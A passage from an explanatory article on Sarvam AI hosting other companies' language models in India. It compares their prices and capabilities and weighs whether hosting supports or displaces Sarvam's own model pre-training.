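| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 14 | 55 | 1 million | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 35 | 90 | 262,000 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 200 | 950 | 1 million | Yes |

Sarvam 105B is the cheapest of these models. Gemma 4 31B costs about three and a half times as much, roughly in line with the extra computation it needs. But Sarvam 105B can't read a photographed form or a very long set of documents, so Sarvam would lose customers who need to do either if it offered only its own language model.

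Kumar replied that running a hosting service doesn't conflict with the long-term aim of training models. He argued that many Indian companies need fast responses and need their data to stay in the country, which global providers don't always offer. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, is also optimistic about India's position.

The timing supports Kumar. Sarvam announced a hosting platform in July, together with the trillion-parameter model, so its move into hosting was not a response to the failure of its own plans. In August, three months before the backlash, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) described deployment as part of the company's strategy. Sarvam also released Prism and 105B-1711 in the month of the dispute.

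The critics still have a point about resources. A GPU that is serving Kimi can't train a Sarvam model, and engineers who tune DeepSeek for customers have less time for research. Both November releases build on the 105B that Sarvam had pre-trained by February, so they don't show that Sarvam is still pre-training models, the most expensive part of development. Profits from hosting could pay for that work, or hosting could replace it if selling other companies' models proves easier. The trillion-parameter model will be the clearest sign of which has happened.
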